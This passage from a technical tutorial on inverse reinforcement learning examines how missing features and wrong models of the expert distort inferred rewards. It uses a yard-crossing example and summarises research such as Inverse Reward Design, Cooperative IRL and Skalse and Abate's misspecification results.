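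### Warning signs

If the features are complete and the expert's policy is the only optimal one, no mixture of other policies can have the same feature expectations as the expert's. In the yard without the puddle feature, such a mixture exists, so no choice of weights can make the smallest margin positive. Zero or negative margins that persist across rounds are therefore a warning sign that the features may be incomplete.

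They can also arise because the expert makes mistakes, the estimates are slightly off, or a comparison policy really is as good as the expert's. The difference vectors help distinguish these causes. A tie is harmless if the policy has the same counts as the expert's, but in the yard the tied routes differ from the expert's by two and four road steps, which is too much for a small estimation error to explain.

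Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner whose features differ from the teacher's. They prove that if the learner's features miss part of the true reward, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the region of possible feature expectations has a smooth boundary. The yard's region has corners, which is why the expert there still ties for best under some reward the learner can express.

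Another warning sign is a weight that changes sign when the designer adds a feature. Consider the expert from the previous section who sometimes errs, with λ = 0.2. Without the puddle feature, the road weight that makes this expert's choices most probable is −0.03 when the long road has ten steps and +0.04 when it has seven. With the puddle feature, the best-fitting weight is −0.1 in both yards, which is correct, so the sign changes in the seven-step yard. A third warning sign is a weight that differs between environments although the expert is the same, as the road weight does here without the puddle feature.

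With a perfectly optimal expert, these last two signs are harder to interpret. The method may return different weights in two yards only because many weights are consistent with each, so it is safer to compare the ranges of consistent weights. Without the puddle feature, the road weight can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in a yard that has the grass and puddle routes but no long road, and anywhere from −0.5 to 0 in a yard that has the grass route and the long road but no puddle route. These ranges share only the value zero. With the puddle feature, the first range widens to −0.5 to 1 and contains the second. Adding a feature cannot reverse a sign that an optimal expert's choices had already determined, because the old weights still fit if the new feature's weight is zero.

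### How much an imitator can lose

Write the true reward as α·φ(s) + ε(s), where the residual ε(s) is the part that the features don't express. (In earlier sections, ε was a tolerance.) Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm then does worse than the expert by at most O(‖ε‖∞), where ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute residual in any state. One can derive the constant for a learned policy that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly:

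1. The two policies collect the same total from α·φ(s), so their values differ only in the residuals they collect.
2. The residual at each step lies between −‖ε‖∞ and ‖ε‖∞, so each policy's discounted total of residuals is between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).
3. The two totals therefore differ by at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

With a largest residual of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1.0, a tenth of the highest possible value if rewards are at most 1. The loss reaches 1.0 only if the expert is always in states with a residual of 0.05 and the learner is always in states with a residual of −0.05.

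The bound is useful only when the missing consideration has a small effect on the reward in every state. If the designer leaves out collisions, and a collision has a reward of −1, the largest residual is 1 and the bound is 20, which rules nothing out when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound is the same even if collisions are possible in only a few states.

Haug and colleagues scale the true weights to length 1 and define the teaching risk as the length of the part that the learner's features leave out. They show that if the learner matches the teacher on its own features, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' full feature expectations. In the yard, the teaching risk is 0.62 if the designer forgets puddles, 0.77 for grass and 0.15 for road. The mixture that matched the expert averages two-thirds of a puddle step more than the expert, so the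 bound is 0.62 × 2/3 = 0.41. At the original scale of the weights, the bound is 0.27, which equals the mixture's actual loss.

An optimal demonstration isn't always the best one for such a learner. In one of their examples, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner has a feature only for the middle cell. The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this from doing the same at the left-hand end, where the rewards are lowest. A teacher who moves between the middle cell and the one to its right risks less, because the mirror image of that behaviour is less harmful.

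Haug and colleagues also ran experiments on 20 by 20 grids with 100 true features, and gave each learner a random set of combinations of those features. The learners' performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower. Learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly large, so the bound is pessimistic in typical cases.

Both bounds apply to imitation in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. They don't limit the error in the weights, which are all the planner has in a new environment. With weights of (0, −1), a robot would be indifferent between a three-step road and a path through 20 puddles, even though the road is worth −0.3 and the path −8 under the true weights.

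### A feature that never varied

A different problem arises if the designer includes a puddle feature but the expert's yard has no puddles. Every difference vector then has a zero for puddles, so the demonstrations don't constrain the puddle weight. None of the warning signs appear, since the true reward is within the span and fits perfectly. The rank test detects this problem but not a missing feature, because it examines only the listed features. The remedy also differs, since even one demonstration among puddles would provide information about the weight.

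Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address the problem of features that never varied. Their robot receives a reward function written by a designer, called the proxy, instead of demonstrations. They treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward and assume that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | α) ∝ exp(β α·μ̃)

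Here α is the list of true weights and μ̃ contains the feature expectations of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over the true weights. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training fit the proxy equally well, so the proxy's weight on a feature that never varied there carries no information about that feature's true weight.

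The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had seen β demonstrations with feature expectations μ̃.

The experiment used grids where a robot has to reach a target. The training grids were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test grids were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not thought of. A robot that followed the proxy reward as written often crossed the lava. One that inferred a distribution over rewards and planned to avoid places where the reward was uncertain entered lava in a smaller share of runs.

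In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. Inference worked about as well when the proxy was a linear function of these measurements. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and could mistake a lava cell for the target. Performance probably dropped because the labels discarded the information in the raw measurements that distinguished lava from other terrain.

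Caution can make a robot choose a worse route. A robot that knows only that the puddle weight is between −1 and 1 has to allow for −1, so it would walk five extra road steps to avoid one puddle step. Under the true weights, the detour reduces the total reward by 0.5, while the puddle would reduce it by 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a pot of gold. They add that their method can't be expected to work unless the reward space contains a good approximation to the true reward, so the method doesn't solve the problem of a missing feature.

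### Detecting that no available feature explains the behaviour

Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't reveal a missing feature either. The probabilities always add up to 1, so some weights look likely even if all of them fit badly. More data can make the observer more confident in the wrong weights. Without the puddle feature, after 1,000 crossings by the expert who sometimes errs, the estimated road weight is −0.03 with a standard error of about 0.003. The observer would confidently rule out the true value of −0.1.

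Even the best-fitting weights match the expert's behaviour poorly. They predict that the expert takes the puddle route 44 per cent of the time and the usual route 33 per cent, but the true figures are 24 and 64 per cent.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this poor fit to detect missing features. They use the previous section's model of an expert who sometimes errs, with β in place of 1/λ and the weights scaled to length 1. Most methods fix β in advance, but they estimate it together with the weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the person's behaviour looks nearly random whatever they might have wanted, which suggests that the features are missing something. In the yard, the best-fitting β drops from 3.2 to 1.5 when we remove the puddle feature.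 Whether 1.5 is low depends on what is normal for the task, and Bobu and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few simulated examples.

Researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for motion efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop.

- When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights.
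- When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for all weights.
- From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently interpreted these as attempts to protect the laptop.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a single demonstration was unclear even though the robot had the right feature. The mathematically best motion drops to table height at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together pointed to the correct weights.

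A missing feature can go unnoticed when one of the included features is correlated with it. Demonstrations from varied starting points are needed to break that correlation. A badly defined feature can also be mistaken for a missing one.

Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the features by the same amount. If someone tilts the cup upright and happens to move it slightly towards the table, the push is harder than it needed to be to change the cup's distance from the table, so the robot learns little from it. In an experiment with 12 participants, this method reduced errors when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference when it had the right feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't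 rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. One would expect this, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. It also becomes less sensitive as the list of features grows, because some combination of weights can explain almost any single demonstration.

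### Adding the missing feature

Once a designer suspects that a feature is missing, the next step is to work out which one. Armstrong wants to give a system part of a goal and have it infer the rest from human behaviour, which he calls goal completion in a companion post. For the rocket, Armstrong proposes the following procedure:

1. Find a policy that matches the expert on the known features but acts differently.
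2. Take a short list of candidate features, ranked by how plausible they are.
3. Add the candidate that best separates the expert's actions from the other policy's.
4. Fit the weights again, and repeat if the behaviour still differs.

The rocket's matching policy often accelerates by 2, and the expert never does. The learner might first add a feature for accelerating by +2 and, in the next round, one for −2. With both, it can reproduce the expert's behaviour. The learner needs the short list because one can always construct a feature that records exactly where the two policies differ, which fits perfectly but is no use in a new environment. Armstrong suggests asking people whether a candidate makes sense before adding it. The post contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work with a long list of candidates or noisy data.

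A teacher who knows the true reward can choose features more directly. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. In 100 experiments with 70 candidate features each, it did consistently better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as simulating the learner with each candidate in turn, and ran much faster. But the teaching risk depends on the true weights, so a designer who is using inverse reinforcement learning to find those weights can't calculate it.

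Adding a very simple feature can sometimes make up for a missing one. The count of total steps was redundant when road, grass and puddles were all features. If puddles are missing, adding that count brings the true reward back within the span, because total steps minus road and grass steps equals puddle steps. Like any extra feature, it requires more demonstrations.

### Nonlinear rewards

If the designer has the right measurements but a weighted sum can't combine them properly, a nonlinear reward can help. Levine and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process method on a simulated highway where the driver goes as fast as possible, but no more than twice the speed of traffic when close to a police vehicle. The features included speed and the distance to police vehicles, but the penalty depended on both at once. On the training highways, with features divided into discrete steps, the method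 was only slightly better than linear ones. On new highways it was much better, because the linear methods' weights worked well enough on the training highways but didn't capture the rule.

Levine and colleagues also used 32 by 32 grids of coloured objects, where being near one colour was bad unless a second colour was also near. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the learned rewards produced behaviour as good as the true reward did. They say that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and that they would expect linear methods to perform about as well as theirs if the designer already had good linear features.

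Unlike the linear programme, the method is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Its search can get stuck in a local optimum, so Levine and colleagues restart it from several random points. Each step also inverts a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of reference states that represent the reward, so they use only a subset of the states as reference states.

A nonlinear reward still can't distinguish states that have the same feature values. With only road and grass features, it could penalise puddles in the original yard, because a puddle step is the only kind that is neither road nor grass. If the yard also had paving, which the features don't count either, paving and puddle steps would have the same feature values, so the method would have to give them the same reward however many demonstrations it had.

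## When the expert does not choose as the method assumes

Suppose the expert in the yard takes the long road half the time, purely out of habit. It dislikes walking as much as before, so the true weights are unchanged, and under them an average crossing is now worth −0.8 instead of −0.6. The expert's feature expectations are (8, 0, 0). The six-step road becomes a comparison policy because the expert no longer always takes it. The difference vectors are (2, 0, 0) for the six-step road, (6, −2, 0) for the grass route, (4, 0, −1) for the puddle route and (−2, 0, 0) for the long road.

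The expert takes more road steps than three of its four rivals, so a higher road weight increases three margins and reduces only one. The summed objective returns weights of (1, −1, −1), with a score of 11. This reward implies that the expert likes walking on roads, and a robot that maximised it would always take the long road. A penalty factor above 6 would reduce the road weight to zero, but no factor would make it negative.

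A weaker habit can have the same effect. If the expert takes the long road on a fraction q of its crossings and the short road on the rest, raising the road weight from zero by h changes the score by (20q − 2)h, so the weight goes to 1 once q exceeds a tenth. Observing more crossings only makes the estimate of the expert's average more precise. It doesn't correct the error, because the method assumes that the expert is optimal and therefore treats anything the expert does regularly as a preference.

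### Errors, habits, short horizons and lessons

Experts depart from the optimum for different reasons, and these reasons affect the inferred weights differently. All the experts in the table have the true weights, and the summed objective compares each of them with all four routes.

| Expert | Average steps (road, grass, puddle) | Returned weights | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
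| Makes random errors | (5.75, 0.06, 0.24) | (−0.02, −1, −0.14) | Short road |
| Takes the long road half the time | (8, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | Long road |
| Looks only two steps ahead | (2, 2, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) | Grass route |
| Teaches by showing three routes | (6.67, 0, 0.33) | (1, −1, 1) | Long road |

The first expert is the one from earlier sections who sometimes errs, with λ = 0.2. Under the true weights, its margin over the short road is −0.10. Its errors are less harmful than the habit because errors that lose a lot of reward are rare. The returned reward still makes the short road best, but it makes a grass step seven times as bad as a puddle step, when the true ratio is 1.25. This happens because the expert mistakenly steps in the puddle far more often than onto the grass. More data removes sampling error but not this distortion. An observer who knows how the errors depend on the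 reward can recover the true weights, as we saw earlier.

For the third expert, suppose that every route begins with two road steps and that the expert has to commit to a route at the start. Looking two steps ahead, it sees no difference between the routes, so it takes the grass route, which leads straight across but is the worst of the four under the true weights. The returned weights give this route margins of 6, 5 and 10 over the other three, so the observer sees no negative margin that would reveal the problem. An observer who knew about the short horizon would learn nothing from these crossings, but would avoid wrongly concluding that the expert likes grass.

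*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person on a grid who sees only one of two rewards and walks to it. An observer who assumes the person chooses nearly optimally would conclude that the other reward can't be much larger. In tests on random problems and a simulated car, irrationality harmed the observer's reward estimates far more when the observer assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when the observer knew the right kind.

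More data can make the error worse for a while. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 post on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work has a reward of −1, finishing earns her an unknown reward R, and finishing early is slightly better. She puts it off until the last day. An optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never, so under a model of an optimal agent with some random noise, each day of waiting is evidence that R is small. After six days, the model assigns very high probability to R being below 1. When Alice finally does the work, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model now explains the whole sequence as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present, never assigns high probability to Alice not caring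 about the paper.

Some of the expert's choices look like errors only because the observer is wrong about the expert's situation. If the short road is closed on half the days, the expert correctly takes the puddle route on those days. An observer who thinks the road was always open can explain the use of both routes only if a puddle step is exactly as bad as two road steps, when it is actually as bad as four. Steinhardt and Evans warn about mistakes of this kind, and about mistakes over what the agent knows. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew may conclude that they wanted a walk.

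### Teaching as a game

The teacher in the table crosses three times, by the short road, the puddle route and the long road, to show the routes in order from best to worst. A person who understood this would learn a lot from the demonstrations. But the method averages the three crossings, which discards their order, and returns a reward for both road and puddle steps.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows its parameters. The robot aims to increase the person's reward, so learning that someone wants coffee doesn't make it want coffee for itself. In the apprenticeship version, the two take turns acting during a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone.

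Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who behaves as an expert would with no robot present. But expert behaviour is generally not the person's best response to a robot that learns this way, because the person can do better overall by giving up some reward during the learning phase to give the robot more information. The usual pairing of expert and learner is therefore not, in general, a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

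Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a grid with two points of high reward. An expert goes to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the maximum is, whereas a teacher visits both points. They give a search algorithm that approximates the best demonstration when the reward is linear in the features, and report that the resulting demonstrations taught the robot better than expert behaviour did. They conclude that designers should expect people to break the optimality assumption to communicate better.

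This kind of teaching works only if the teacher knows how the robot learns. The teacher in the yard chose a lesson that would suit a human pupil but works badly for a method that averages. The theory's optimal pair of strategies likewise depends on the teacher and robot being able to coordinate perfectly in advance.

### Rules that allow for an imperfect expert

Later methods replace the assumption of strict optimality with one that tolerates mistakes. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, keep the idea of a margin. With a slack variable ζ for the expert's shortfall, the problem is

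minimise ½‖α‖² + Cζ

subject to α·μ_E ≥ α·μ(π) + L(π) − ζ for every policy π, and ζ ≥ 0

L(π) measures how much π differs from the demonstration, so the expert has to outscore very different policies by a larger margin than similar ones. The constant C sets how heavily the rule penalizes a shortfall in that margin, called slack. Among rewards with the same slack, the rule selects the one with the smallest weights.

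Suppose L is 1 for every rival in the yard. If the expert always takes the short road and C is large, the rule returns (−0.25, −1, −1.5), which points in the same direction as the weights from the worst-case objective under the Euclidean bound. For the expert with the habit, the constraints for the two roads require both 2 × (road weight) and −2 × (road weight) to be at least 1 − ζ. The slack ζ must then be at least 1, and zero weights achieve that minimum, so the rule returns the zero reward. This reward is uninformative, but it doesn't send the robot down the long road.

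Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the earlier model of an expert who sometimes errs. If φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of trajectory ξ, actions have certain outcomes and λ is 1, then

P(ξ | α) = exp(α·φ(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(α·φ(ξ′))

The method selects the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. With these weights, the model's feature expectations equal the expert's. Many distributions over trajectories have those expectations, but the model's distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed the method for noisy, imperfect data from real driving, and used it to infer drivers' route preferences and predict their destinations from partial routes. When outcomes are random, a later version uses the full objective behind the model, which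 is reward plus λ times entropy at every step.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a distribution over rewards:

P(α | data) ∝ P(α) × Π_t [exp(βQ_α(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_a exp(βQ_α(s_t, a))]

This is the model of the expert behind Brown and Niekum's bound, with β in place of c and Q_α for the value of an action under weights α. Such an expert is called Boltzmann-rational. A mistake by the expert makes the rewards it contradicts less probable but doesn't rule them out. The method doesn't have to select a single reward, though a user can get one by taking the mean of the distribution. Where the demonstrations contain no information, the prior P(α) determines the answer.

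The maximum-likelihood rule drops the prior and picks the best-fitting weights:

maximise Σ_t log π̃(a_t | s_t; α)

Here π̃ is the designer's chosen model of the expert, so the rule can include a habit or a short horizon if the designer knows about it. If several weight vectors fit equally well, the rule doesn't determine which one to use. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) notes that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to this rule with a Boltzmann-rational expert, and that practitioners prefer it to the Bayesian version because it scales better to large problems.

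These probabilistic rules handle the habit in the yard better than the summed objective does. If the expert takes the short road in 60 per cent of crossings and the long road in 40 per cent, the maximum-entropy model with λ = 0.2 gives a road weight of −0.2 × log(60/40)/4 = −0.02. This weight has the right sign but a fifth of the true size, whereas the summed objective still returns 1. The road weight is zero if the expert takes both roads equally often and positive if the expert takes the long road more often. Because the expert never touches grass or puddles, the model gives them ever larger penalties unless a bound or a prior keeps those weights finite.

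Predicting behaviour well on average is also weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a detail of the plan slightly wrong may predict fewer.

Most early versions of these rules change how they model the expert's choices but keep the linear features, so a missing feature remains a problem. The Bayesian formula doesn't require linear features. One early exception is *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), which extended maximum-margin planning to construct new features during training and applied it to outdoor and legged robots.

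### How wrong the model of the expert can be

No simple model describes people exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) cite evidence that human demonstrations differ detectably from those generated with the standard models. They ask when an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model will still recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

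They prove that if the method assumes an optimal expert, no departure from that assumption is safe. The Boltzmann-rational model is much more tolerant, and works for any expert who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, however they choose among the rest. The yard example has the same threshold, because the road weight changes sign when the long road becomes more common than the short one.

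A stricter test requires the recovered reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Under this test, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the version with entropy at each step tolerates only a wrong value of λ. These guarantees largely still hold when the reward must be linear in known features.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this pass-or-fail test with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance between the recovered reward and the true one can be about 0.5 or more.

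Potential-based shaping explains the result for the discount factor, because it preserves the optimal policy only at the discount factor used to construct it. In the two-room example, a step that starts in A earns 1 and a step that starts in B earns 0. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 in A and −200 in B, the shaped rewards are 1 for staying in A, −179 for moving from A to B, 200 for moving from B to A, and 20 for staying in B.

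| Policy, starting in A | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 11.1 |
| Move to B and stay | 1 | 23.2 |

An expert with the original reward and γ = 0.91 stays in A. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 may infer the shaped reward, since it also makes A best at γ = 0.9. A robot that plans with the shaped reward and γ = 0.91 will move to B.

Linear features can exclude this counterexample, because a reward that depends only on the current room can't contain the shaping term. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward. But linear features don't make the method robust to large errors about the expert's horizon. When the expert looked two steps ahead, the method returned a reward for grass even though the true reward was within the span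 of the yard's features.

Their other main result is that a model is robust to small changes in the expert's observed behaviour exactly when very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. No model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward meets this condition if all rewards are possible. For example, suppose the yard's weights are a hundredth of their true size, with λ = 0.2. The expert then chooses almost at random and takes the short road in 25.4 per cent of crossings. Reversing the sign of every weight gives the opposite reward but lowers this figure by less than one percentage point, to 24.6 per cent.

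The box bound permits both sets of weights. In the yard, fixing the length of the weight vector instead would exclude such pairs. But this wouldn't help if every reward function of that length were possible, because almost all of the length could come from shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

### A more favourable result

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they first prove a negative result. In any problem with continuous actions, and for any data set, there is an expert whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state but whose reward is far from the inferred one. This expert's action probabilities differ from the model's at exactly the observed actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

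Hong and colleagues' positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the log probability of each action curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least a fixed amount c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real and assumed policies, so a better model of the expert lowers this upper bound. In the yard, the maximum-entropy model satisfies the condition as long as the weights are bounded. The real expert has to satisfy it too, which is harder to check. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

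There is also a bound on the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 8.9. This guarantees little, since even a model that predicts a random choice has a divergence of only 1.4 from an expert who always takes the same action. The bound becomes useful only when the two discount factors are much closer.

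The experiments are more encouraging than these constants. On three small grids, simulated experts underestimated either the randomness of their movements or the importance of later rewards. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model of the expert. Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate the players, the inferred reward became more accurate, with no sudden large errors.

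Both sets of experiments had only one unknown parameter, the reward at the goal on the grids and the position of the landing pad in the game, which left little room for the trade-offs between weights that caused trouble in the yard. Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that it measures error by the squared distance between rewards. Two rewards can be very close by this measure yet rank policies in opposite orders, as the tiny weights in the yard do.

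Skalse and Abate study what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues study what usually happens when the reward is identified and the expert's errors are natural. A designer with a few well-chosen features and varied demonstrations is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues study, but has to establish that the reward is identified before relying on their results.

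### Separating reward from irrationality

Any assumed model of the expert may be wrong, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the model and the reward cannot be learned together from the same behaviour without further assumptions, even by an observer who knows exactly what the expert does in every state.

We can describe an expert as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the expert's rationality and biases. The observer knows only the policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π regardless of the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward, and observing the expert in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

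The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits determines π by a very short calculation, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Some absurd pairs follow from π by another short calculation. In one, the expert doesn't care about anything and acts out π mechanically. In another, it is perfectly rational and its only reward is for doing what π prescribes. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
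3. A reasonable pair, one that fits human judgements about bias, contains information that π doesn't, such as how strong each bias is. It is therefore more complex than the absurd pairs.

If (p, R) fits the expert's behavior, then so does the opposite reward, −R, paired with a planner that does for any reward what p would do for its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. In the yard example, describing the expert as disliking walking but having a habit is about as simple as describing it as liking walking but being bad at getting what it wants.

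Armstrong and Mindermann assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. Program length depends on the language, and in a contrived one the reasonable pair could be the shortest of all. The third step of their argument is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative evidence. For example, cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people change their minds about which choices are rational. Without that step, the reasonable pair might be about as simple as the absurd ones, but a preference for simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

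Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a sensible reward or a normal bias. These can't be learned from observation, but a designer can build them in. For example, the second model of Alice's procrastination considered only agents who are nearly optimal or discount hyperbolically. Because this restricted the possible planners, her behaviour was informative about her reward.

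It is an open question how few assumptions would be enough. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge. In the yard example, the expert could tell the observer that it takes the long road out of habit. But an observer who trusts that statement over the expert's choice of route is still assuming something about how the expert's words and actions relate to its reward.
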